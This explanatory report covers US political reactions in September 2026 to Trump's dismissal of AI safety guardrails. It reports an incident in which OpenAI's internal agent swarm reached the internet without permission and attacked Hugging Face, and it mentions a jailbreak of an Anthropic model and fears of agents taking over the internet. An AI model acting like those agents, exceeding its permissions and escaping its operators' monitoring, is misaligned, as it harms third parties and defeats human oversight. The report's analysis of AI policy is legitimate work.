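# Republican and Democratic reactions to Trump's rejection of AI guardrails in September 2026

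## What did Trump reject on September 14, 2026, and why then?

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax in a series of posts on his social media platform, Truth Social, and wrote that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong president. Two days earlier, the head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had urged the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed. Congressional elections were seven weeks away. Politicians in both parties now had to say whether the government should hold AI companies to safety rules or leave safety to the companies and the White House.

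The dispute centres on "guardrails", which here means any rule, test or limit meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether a legislature or a company writes it. Self-regulation usually means that companies write and enforce the rules themselves, with no legal duty to do so. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which come from a small number of large developers. Much of it also concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers with little human help. The gravest fear that Trump dismissed is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

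### The June order and the June ban

Trump returned to office in 2025 as an opponent of AI regulation. According to the White House fact sheet for his June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he scrapped the Biden administration's AI policies, called for a search for burdensome regulations to remove, and in December 2025 signed an order against differing state AI laws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and the administration began work on an order about such models.

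Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. He signed a revised text in private on June 2. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the revision cut the government's proposed review window from 90 days to 30.

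The order created a voluntary review framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model before releasing it. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack. They were also to design the framework and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish the result, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

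Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how much of a shift the order was. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the order and in a national security memorandum that followed on June 6. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* instead emphasized a passage that expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Both readings fit the text, because the administration had set up testing for frontier models without requiring any developer to take part.

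Ten days after the signing, the administration used compulsion instead. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the episode from interviews with people on several sides. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes, and by evening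 it had imposed export controls.

Export controls are legal limits on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. On paper, the directive only required Anthropic to seek US approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). But Anthropic had no way to limit access to Americans, as the journalist Ingram noted in a round-up of the episode, so the company switched both models off for all users until July 1.

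Trump spoke mildly about this at the time. On June 19 he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order and that he did not regard the company as a security threat. He came closest to stating a general policy on July 2, the day after the models came back, when he said, "You need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Bloomberg, quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible*).

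### The July attack and the September essay

Later that month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a swarm of AI agents internally when, without its permission, they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. People who worry about loss of control had until then argued mostly from smaller cases and from theory. The attack gave them a larger case, though it was far from an attempt to destroy humanity.

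*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, recounts warnings from inside the company in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent within ten years.

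On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI was becoming able to help build the next generation of AI, which speeds up development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and how plausible it is depends on how fast the agents and the defences against them improve.

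Amodei proposed a three-part plan. He did not ask for a moratorium, a legally imposed halt to AI development, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that he committed Anthropic to the first part of the plan whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea over the weekend.

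Amodei and Altman, the two main voices, wanted somewhat different things from Washington. Amodei wrote as a long-standing advocate of "well-considered regulation". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that political institutions were responding far too slowly and compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Altman made a narrower request, naming only international coordination as something the companies would need their government for. He accepted that pacing has a downside, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

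David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without any regulatory framework (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). That is true of a single company, as Anthropic's own commitment shows, but much less true of an industry. A company that slows down alone falls behind those that do not, which is the "race to the bottom" Amodei described, and no American company can negotiate with China. Sacks's reply therefore addresses the first step of a slowdown better than it addresses Altman's request.

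### From Ireland to the "Hoax Buster"

As late as Sunday, September 13, an observer could reasonably have expected a modest proposal for AI regulation. Reporters asked Trump that day, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before blaming unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said twice that whoever wins with AI wins, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials would meet that week on next steps and that Trump might also hear from members of Congress.

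The posts began the next morning. In *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*, Reese (2026) gives the times and counts seven posts on AI in almost ten hours. Reese is a fierce critic of the president, so the commentary is a poor guide to Trump's motives.

Trump published the first post at 9:58 a.m., and it contained most of his argument. He wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and he named Amodei, "who is now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which pleased only China. Scribner noted that Trump did not say what his administration had stopped, and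 that the White House did not immediately respond when asked.

At 11:23 a.m., Trump wrote that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot" and warned against killing the "Golden Goose". In a long post at 1:33 p.m., he called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, and listed it alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026) examined that post's factual claims in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that Beijing would put no obstacles in AI's way, but gave no source. He also wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits are too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres the week before, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

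Trump posted three more times between 4:30 and 4:53 p.m. In the first post, according to Reese's transcription, he called the people raising the alarm "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted, without offering evidence, that the public would soon learn they were working for people without America's interests at heart. In the other two he returned to the hoax claim and called himself a "hoax buster", as Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reported. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Huang put him on speaker and the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the technology well, but Nvidia sells the chips that fill the data centres,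 and a slower AI race would probably mean fewer orders.

In the 1:33 post, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", implying that none had and that something else must be going on. Critics of Anthropic suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Trent makes that case and calls the word "frontier" a moat. But the two suspicions conflict, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies wouldn't protect them from rivals. If the rules would protect them, the companies have an ordinary commercial reason to want them. A plainer explanation is that a company may accept a limit that costs it money as long as the limit binds its competitors too. Amodei and Altman's requests for rules are therefore weak evidence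 of a conspiracy, though this doesn't settle whether the two men were sincere.

Trump's statement that China was happy has less support. The only public evidence from the same Monday goes against it. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised the calls for a slowdown and complained of "fear-mongering". Beijing might still privately welcome an American pause, and a government's public statements are a poor guide to its hopes.

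The essay and its endorsements were the immediate cause, but other issues were also pressing. Xi was due in the United States later in September, and AI was likely to be on the agenda. Data centres had become an election issue because of their effects on farmland, water and electricity bills, and candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects while Trump continued to support them. He wrote of "AI and Data Centers" together, as the target of a single conspiracy. Grouping them this way makes a warning about runaway agents and a farmer's complaint about a power line the same kind of attack on what he called the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", although a person can make either complaint without the other.

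Between July and September 14, Trump changed his position on the principle of guardrails and his tone toward Anthropic, but not his policy. In July, and still on September 13, he granted that some guardrails were needed but wanted few of them. On September 14 he wrote that the only one needed was himself. His tone toward Anthropic went from "very responsibly" to the "perfect little angel". He had proposed no binding safety rule in July and withdrew none in September, the June order remained in force, and he still cited the race with China as his reason for doing little, as he had in May. He also promised to "continue" stopping companies from doing bad things. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report, accordingly interpreted the first post as a statement that guardrails already exist.

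That reading shows a tension in the day's posts, since it is odd to boast of having stopped a danger that is a hoax. The posts are consistent if Trump meant takeover by machines when he wrote "hoax" and ordinary misuse, such as hacking, when he wrote of bad things. The June action fits this position. The Hugging Face attack fits less well, because it was hacking but the agents did it without permission.

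### How far existing powers reach

A person can believe that the government already has enough power without calling anything a hoax, so that claim should be tested seriously. The June action is the best evidence for it, and anyone who says the government was helpless in September 2026 has to account for that action. The Commerce Department cut off every user's access to two of the world's most capable models within hours of first contacting the company, without a new law or a vote in Congress.

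The department, however, used a power over who may receive a technology. It could bar foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, everyone lost access. A company that could verify citizenship might have kept its American customers, and any danger the model posed in their hands would have remained. A rule about recipients also doesn't govern how a developer tests a model, how closely it watches its agents or when it reports an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so there was no foreign customer to cut off. A directive like the one in June might have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the system, but it would not have required anyone to monitor it better.

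Criminal law has a different gap. Trump's June order told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing statutes against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Those statutes fit cases where a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank. But they generally require that a person meant to break in, and they apply once the harm is done. When agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who intended the attack.

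The voluntary framework might have filled the gap between these two, since it concerns models before release. But the order disclaims licensing and preclearance, so the framework could not compel a developer to submit a model, wait for the results or fix any problems the tests found. It may have had more force in practice than its text gave it, since a developer who remembered Anthropic's 90 minutes had good reason to volunteer. But that pressure came from the threat of export controls. The framework was also unpublished, so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to or whether they complied.

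Courts can also take such powers away. Before the June episode, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred government agencies and contractors from using its technology. According to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), it did so because Anthropic refused to remove its limits on using its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Those limits were guardrails in the sense used in this debate, and the government was punishing the company for keeping them. Anthropic sued, and a September 8 briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), lists a court decision striking down the designation. On September 14, Trump wrote of "tremendous" power over these companies.

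The government had shown that it could stop a release, but it had no standing power to require precautions beforehand. Stopping a release depended on officials noticing a danger and choosing to act. In June they noticed because Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that this approach also gave foreign governments and companies a reason not to build on American AI, because they had watched Washington switch off an American model overnight. That is the opposite of what Trump wants from the race with China.

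## What did Vice President Vance say, and was it caution or support?

Vice President JD Vance answered reporters' questions about AI the same morning and sounded milder than Trump. He said the administration was concerned about the technology and wanted to regulate it "smartly", but that he distrusted the companies asking for regulation. Most of his caution was about those companies. His position on AI itself was close to what Trump had said in Ireland the day before, and he did not call the danger a hoax.

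### The remarks of September 14

The fullest English account is *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. Asked about the weekend's calls to pause AI development, Vance said it was "something that we're concerned by", but that the administration wanted to "make sure that we regulate smartly". He did not endorse a pause. He said the United States was in a long-term AI race with China and had to "stay ahead of the curve".

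Vance then said that AI has risks and benefits, but that he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging" for rules. The request struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse", and he added, "I think we just have to be careful about this." He named no company and did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

Reporters also asked whether Congress or the administration should take the lead. Vance wanted the two to agree on "any regulatory regime" so that it would last and have real consensus behind it. When pressed on whether people should be frightened, he said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything", but acknowledged that every technology carries risks, according to PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026).

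Vance was in Kansas City, Missouri, that day for an event at an FBI field office, according to a photo caption in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026). The journalist Rupar (2026) posted a clip of the "Trojan horse" answer at 9:57 a.m. Eastern time, one minute before Trump's first post of the day. Vance therefore spoke before Trump wrote that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president. He may well have known what Trump thought, but he was not responding to the posts.

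### How the press read him

Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, compared Vance's answers with Trump's first post and described the two men's views as similar. Stan went a little further, writing that Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had "backed" Trump. Other outlets interpreted Vance's remarks as a warning. CBN News, in the headline of *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), described him as warning of "Frankenstein", a word he used on a podcast soon afterwards. Galbraith called Vance's performance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

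Part of the disagreement comes from treating caution about AI and caution about AI companies as the same thing, though a person can have either without the other. Vance's plainest call for care, "we just have to be careful about this", came directly after the Trojan horse remark, so "this" was the companies' request. He also expressed caution about AI itself, but gave few details. He said there were risks without naming one and mentioned regulation without proposing any. The only consideration he spelled out was the race with China, which is an argument for moving faster.

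Vance supported the administration's position as it stood on Sunday night and added a suspicion of the companies. PBS News reported that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation that day but gave no specifics, and Vance's words fit that position almost exactly. They fit Trump's posts less well, because a regulatory regime agreed between Congress and the White House would be a guardrail other than the president. Stan's "backed" is therefore fair if it means that Vance shared Trump's opposition to a slowdown and his reason for it, but misleading if readers take it to mean that he endorsed the posts.

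Vance's words don't show whether Galbraith is right about his motives. Vance could have given the same answers because he is preparing to run for president or because he is ambivalent about AI.

### The regulatory capture argument

Vance compared the AI industry's calls for tighter regulation to a Trojan horse but did not say what he thought they concealed. 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business newspaper, took him to mean in *미 밴스 부통령 “AI 업계의 규제강화 요구, 트로이 목마 같아”* (2026) that new rules would raise barriers to entry and so favour the large companies already in the market. This inference is reasonable because Vance had raised the idea before. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, Vance suggested in a February 2025 speech in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply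 want to crush their future competitors.

This is the regulatory capture argument. Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed. A developer spends roughly the same on the lawyers, outside audit and reports it needs to comply whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the expense takes a far bigger share of a small firm's revenue. Some small firms then close, sell themselves to a larger one, or never start because investors expect the expense. The large firms pay too, but they end up with fewer rivals, which can be worth more to them than the rule costs. They also have the engineers and lobbyists to shape the rule around what they already do. If all of this holds, asking for regulation is ordinary good business for a large firm, and the request alone is no evidence that the technology is dangerous.

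Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, and 20 percent for a firm with $100 million. If the small firm closes and the large one picks up its $100 million of sales at a 20 percent profit margin, the large firm makes an extra $20 million, enough to cover its compliance cost. If a second small rival closes, the large firm comes out ahead.

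The example fits frontier AI less well than it fits most industries. Training a frontier model costs so much that a firm earning $100 million could hardly attempt it unless investors put in many times that sum. A rule that covered only frontier models would therefore apply mostly to firms that can afford to comply. The argument is stronger against broad rules that also cover small companies building on those models.

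Vance's "Trojan horse" argument also applies differently to a slowdown than to paperwork. A cap on how capable any model may be would hurt the leading companies by letting others catch up, while a limit on how fast each company may improve would keep the leaders in front. According to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, Amodei asked for independent oversight of model development, industry-wide regulation and a global agreement. Whether these measures would protect Anthropic depends on what the rules limit.

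Vance soon made it harder to read him as accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. On the All-In podcast, he said he did not know Amodei well but that everyone he knew described him as earnest, as Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported on September 16. He added, "It's not cynical. It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this." Vance was passing on other people's opinion of one executive, so he could still have suspected the rest. But on the podcast he criticized the idea of answering the danger with a "one-world governance structure", so he may have been as worried about international control of American AI as about companies seeking protection from small rivals.

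### Replies to the argument, and why companies ask

The most practical reply is to exempt small developers by applying the law only above a certain revenue, or only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In the example, an exemption would eliminate the small firm's cost and leave the large firm at a slight disadvantage, the reverse of capture. But a growing firm would face the full cost all at once when it crossed the threshold, and large firms can lobby over where the threshold is set. A threshold set in computing power also covers smaller and smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. These problems are reasons to draft the threshold carefully and revise it, but they don't show that safety rules must favour the biggest companies.

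Another reply is that a self-interested request can still be right. A restaurant chain might favour hygiene inspections because they hurt its cheaper competitors, but the inspections could still prevent food poisoning. A company's motive matters when a government decides how far to trust the company's own account of the danger, but it has no bearing on evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of what Altman hoped to gain from regulation two months later. The sensible response to a suspected Trojan horse is to read the proposed rule and work out who would pay.

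Companies' reasons for asking are probably mixed too. They may be afraid of what they are building, and they may accept limits on themselves if their rivals are also limited. A clear federal standard could help them defend against lawsuits. OpenAI, whose agents had just broken into another company, had an obvious reason to look responsible.

The companies' actions over time help to separate these motives. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman dismissed the need for further AI restrictions in Europe at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. OpenAI was already one of the largest developers, so if it had mainly wanted protection from small rivals, it would have had a reason to welcome rules then too. His later support for pacing fits better with alarm or embarrassment after July, though European and American rules would affect his company differently. Anthropic had committed itself to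 the first part of Amodei's plan whatever its competitors did. Taking on a burden alone does not protect a company from rivals, so this commitment is decent evidence against the purely cynical explanation, at least for that part of the plan.

### Could regulation protect the companies and also bankrupt them?

Trump's bankruptcy claim and the capture argument can't both be true of the same rule and the same company. In the example, the $20 million rule would have to cost $20 billion to take 40 percent of the large firm's revenue.

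Both claims can be true of different rules. Trump wrote of regulation that would bankrupt the companies "if strongly implemented". The companies could ask for mild rules, expecting audits and reports, and a later government could impose a long halt on new models that they can't survive. Both claims can also be true of different companies, since a rule that bankrupts a heavily indebted developer may send its customers to a richer one. Neither Trump nor Vance made this argument, which would require specifying the rule and the company, and neither man specified them on September 14.

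### From Paris to "Skynet"

Vance's distrust of the companies has changed less than his tone about the technology. In Paris he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing growth that benefits workers. Platformer quotes him as saying that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he did not reject all law. A London Business School analysis notes his promise that American laws would keep large and small technology companies on a "level playing field".

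Newsquawk's undated summary, *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, reports that Vance called a "hyper-monopolist" that dominates the field and influences government the biggest AI risk, and said the United States must be willing to use antitrust law. The Trojan horse suspicion of September 14 belongs to the same line of thought.

Vance had also expressed unease about AI before that week. Earlier in 2026, he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) covered a podcast interview from around the start of September in which he spoke of "dark energy" around some AI companies, mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Lotz contrasted his tone with the administration's push for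 deregulation. But these worries concerned how people use and relate to AI, and Vance did not connect them to any safety rule for developers.

On the All-In podcast, Vance came closer to proposing a policy, though he left it to the companies to carry out. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, and if it was too late for that, they should build defences against it. Taken literally, this asks for more than Amodei did, who wanted only to slow down. But each company would have to stop alone while its rivals carried on, which was also the problem with Sacks's reply. Vance also complained that firms desperate to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get the tools they needed. The complaint has some merit, because defenders need to find their flaws before attackers do. But it is hard to reconcile with the administration's decision in June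 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over their hacking abilities. The two positions are compatible only if someone decides which defenders to trust, and Vance did not say who should.

At the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, Vance gave his clearest statement of which AI risks worried him. He said many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and "that's just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far and warned that careless developers could build products that hurt people. Vance thus dismissed a takeover by machines but took misuse by people seriously, a distinction Trump's posts had not made explicit. The July attack is hard to place in either category.

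He also said that regulation "can actually make us safer", but "only if they're careful and only if they're deliberate". Before building a large new regime, he wanted to try competition and existing product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. Liability gives developers a reason to take care and needs no new agency. But it pays out only after the harm, and the damages from an accident on the scale Amodei described, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could exceed what a developer could pay. A lawsuit that a large company can settle may also put a small one out of business, so liability somewhat favors big firms, as Vance suspected regulation does. Competition rewards safety when customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, but Amodei also blamed competitive pressure for the race. If the existing tools fell short, Vance said,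 the government could "build it out from there".

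## How did Speaker Johnson and other Republicans in Congress respond?

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that Congress should not take the lead. Several Republican senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were more open to a law. But neither chamber voted on an AI safety bill in the two weeks after Trump's posts. House members left on September 16 to campaign for the midterm elections, and on September 29 a Republican senator blocked a Democratic attempt to pass a bill in the Senate.

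### Johnson's comments from September 13 to 15

Johnson took his position before Trump posted anything. Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that calls for him to cancel the House recess and pass a safety law began in the week of the warnings from inside Anthropic. He answered on Sunday, September 13, the morning after Amodei's essay. Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* that he said on CNN that if the companies wanted to slow down, "that's fine", but Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because "China will overlap us". On NBC he said he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had a solution". He also said the country needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", and Americans should not panic.

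That night Johnson posted that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails around the technology". Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, quotes the post and Johnson's remark to reporters on Monday that legislatures have a reflex "to cover things up with red tape". By then Trump had written that AI needed no guardrail but himself. Johnson did not go that far, saying on Monday that "We may need to do something", but he added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer.

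Johnson was firmer at his press conference on Tuesday, September 15. He said the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he added. He said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. He also announced that he and Trump, who had spoken on Monday night, were "summoning" the heads of the big AI companies to the White House.

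Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported two further remarks that most coverage left out. Johnson rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" when they met. He also named two guardrails he liked, independent auditors and transparency from developers.

There is little evidence that the Monday night conversation changed Johnson's mind. He spoke of guardrails on Sunday and of self-regulation on Tuesday, but he had already said on Sunday that companies could slow themselves down and that Congress should not impose a halt. On Tuesday he was still listing guardrails.

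### Where he deferred and where he argued for himself

Johnson chose to defer to the White House. PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) summarized his position on Monday morning as being that Trump, rather than Congress, should "summon everyone together" and take the lead. In March, on the day the administration released its own plan for national AI legislation, he and other Republican leaders had declared that "Congress must take action", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*. This time the White House had no plan for Congress to pass, and he wanted Congress to wait.

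Johnson's dislike of regulation was his own, though, and predated Trump's posts. Four days after that March statement, he told a technology forum that America would win the AI race if government "resists the siren song of control" and industry acted as a "patriotic partner", according to Elkind (2026) in *Johnson says US will win AI race*. The claim that labs can simply slow themselves down came from Sacks, who had made it late on Saturday. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Phifer and Basu (2026) noted the similarity between the two men's remarks.

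Johnson also said on CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models, and that the companies had "very different ideas on what the guardrails should be". On Monday evening he told reporters that members of Congress were not the experts because they were not in the labs. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, mention that Johnson had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot.

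On Tuesday, Johnson pointed to a 273-page report that a bipartisan House task force had published in December 2024 and said "we're right there where we need to be". Moments later, he said Congress could not turn the report into a bill because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like", according to Shutt's *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability* (2026). He gave a fuller explanation two weeks later, which his office published in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He said the labs had moved so far ahead that much of what Congress wrote in 2024 was now obsolete, and that consensus had been "elusive" in both Congress and the industry.

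Johnson's argument has some merit, because a law that fixed today's tests in detail could be out of date within a year or two. But Congress rarely understands an industry as well as the industry does. It still regulates aircraft and medicines by setting goals and leaving the technical details to agencies that can hire experts and revise the rules. Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because the labs will presumably be further ahead next year. And if lawmakers can't judge the danger because only the companies have the latest information, Congress has a reason to make them disclose it.

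### Can companies slow down when their rivals do not?

As Johnson said, any one company can slow down. Whether several competitors can slow down together, and keep doing so, depends on what each would gain by moving faster than the others.

In a simple example with invented scores, two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 3, because the risk of an accident is higher. If only one races, it takes the market and scores 5, while the other scores 1. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, scoring 5 instead of 4 if the other slows down and 3 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and score 3, although both would have preferred 4. Promises don't help, because each gains by breaking its promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an outside authority that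 penalizes racing.

Now suppose racing alone is frightening enough to score only 3.5. A developer will still race if its rival does, but it would rather slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same. The companies then need trust and a way to check on each other, and they might manage without a law.

Johnson's argument works in the second case. Public statements from that weekend give it some support. According to Basu, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company had all called for a slower race by Monday morning, and people who fear the race may not want to win it by any means necessary. Johnson also thought that the market would push the companies. Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026) quotes him as saying on September 29 that they "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors and customers.

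Investors may instead push developers to keep racing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves when they could maximize the value of the shares instead. A developer about to hold an IPO, its first sale of shares to the public, gains a great deal from having the best model on the market, while most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. That moves the score for racing alone back towards 5. There are also more than two developers, and one that keeps racing can be enough to make the others resume racing.

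It is also hard to check whether rivals are slowing down, because a company cannot easily see how fast another is training a model in private. An outside auditor could, but only if the rival gave the auditor access and hid nothing. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so the companies might need the government's permission even for a voluntary slowdown. For these reasons, Johnson's claim that "they don't need the government" is too simple, but the government would not necessarily have to order the slowdown itself. It could permit an agreement, give auditors a right of entry and punish false reports.

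Self-regulation is easier to defend for safety testing than for the pace of development. A developer can test its models and watch its agents without falling far behind. But the company that finds an awkward result also decides what to do about it. OpenAI was responsible for monitoring its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A legal standard might not have prevented that attack, but the attack weakens the case for leaving testing and monitoring to developers.

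### What the China argument rules out

Trump, who was in Ireland, made the same argument about China on the Sunday that Johnson made it on television, PBS News reported. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium. The summary attached to Murphy's article went further than he had, describing him as warning that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI at all. The difference matters because few of the proposals in Congress were for a moratorium.

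The clearest call for a halt came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had also called for a slower pace. So Johnson was arguing against a position that some politicians did hold. But the bills with Republican sponsors would have required measures such as published safety plans, government tests and a way to switch a model off in an emergency. Johnson could have scheduled any of the House bills among them without halting AI development.

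Testing models before release would help China less than a one-year moratorium that China ignored. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American developers are eight months ahead. The moratorium would leave them four months behind. If the law instead made developers hand each model to the government 45 days before release, the period in a bill that Senate Democrats put forward on September 29, their lead in released models would shrink once, to about six and a half months. The delays would not add up, and the lead inside the labs need not shrink at all, because developers could train the next model while officials tested the last one.

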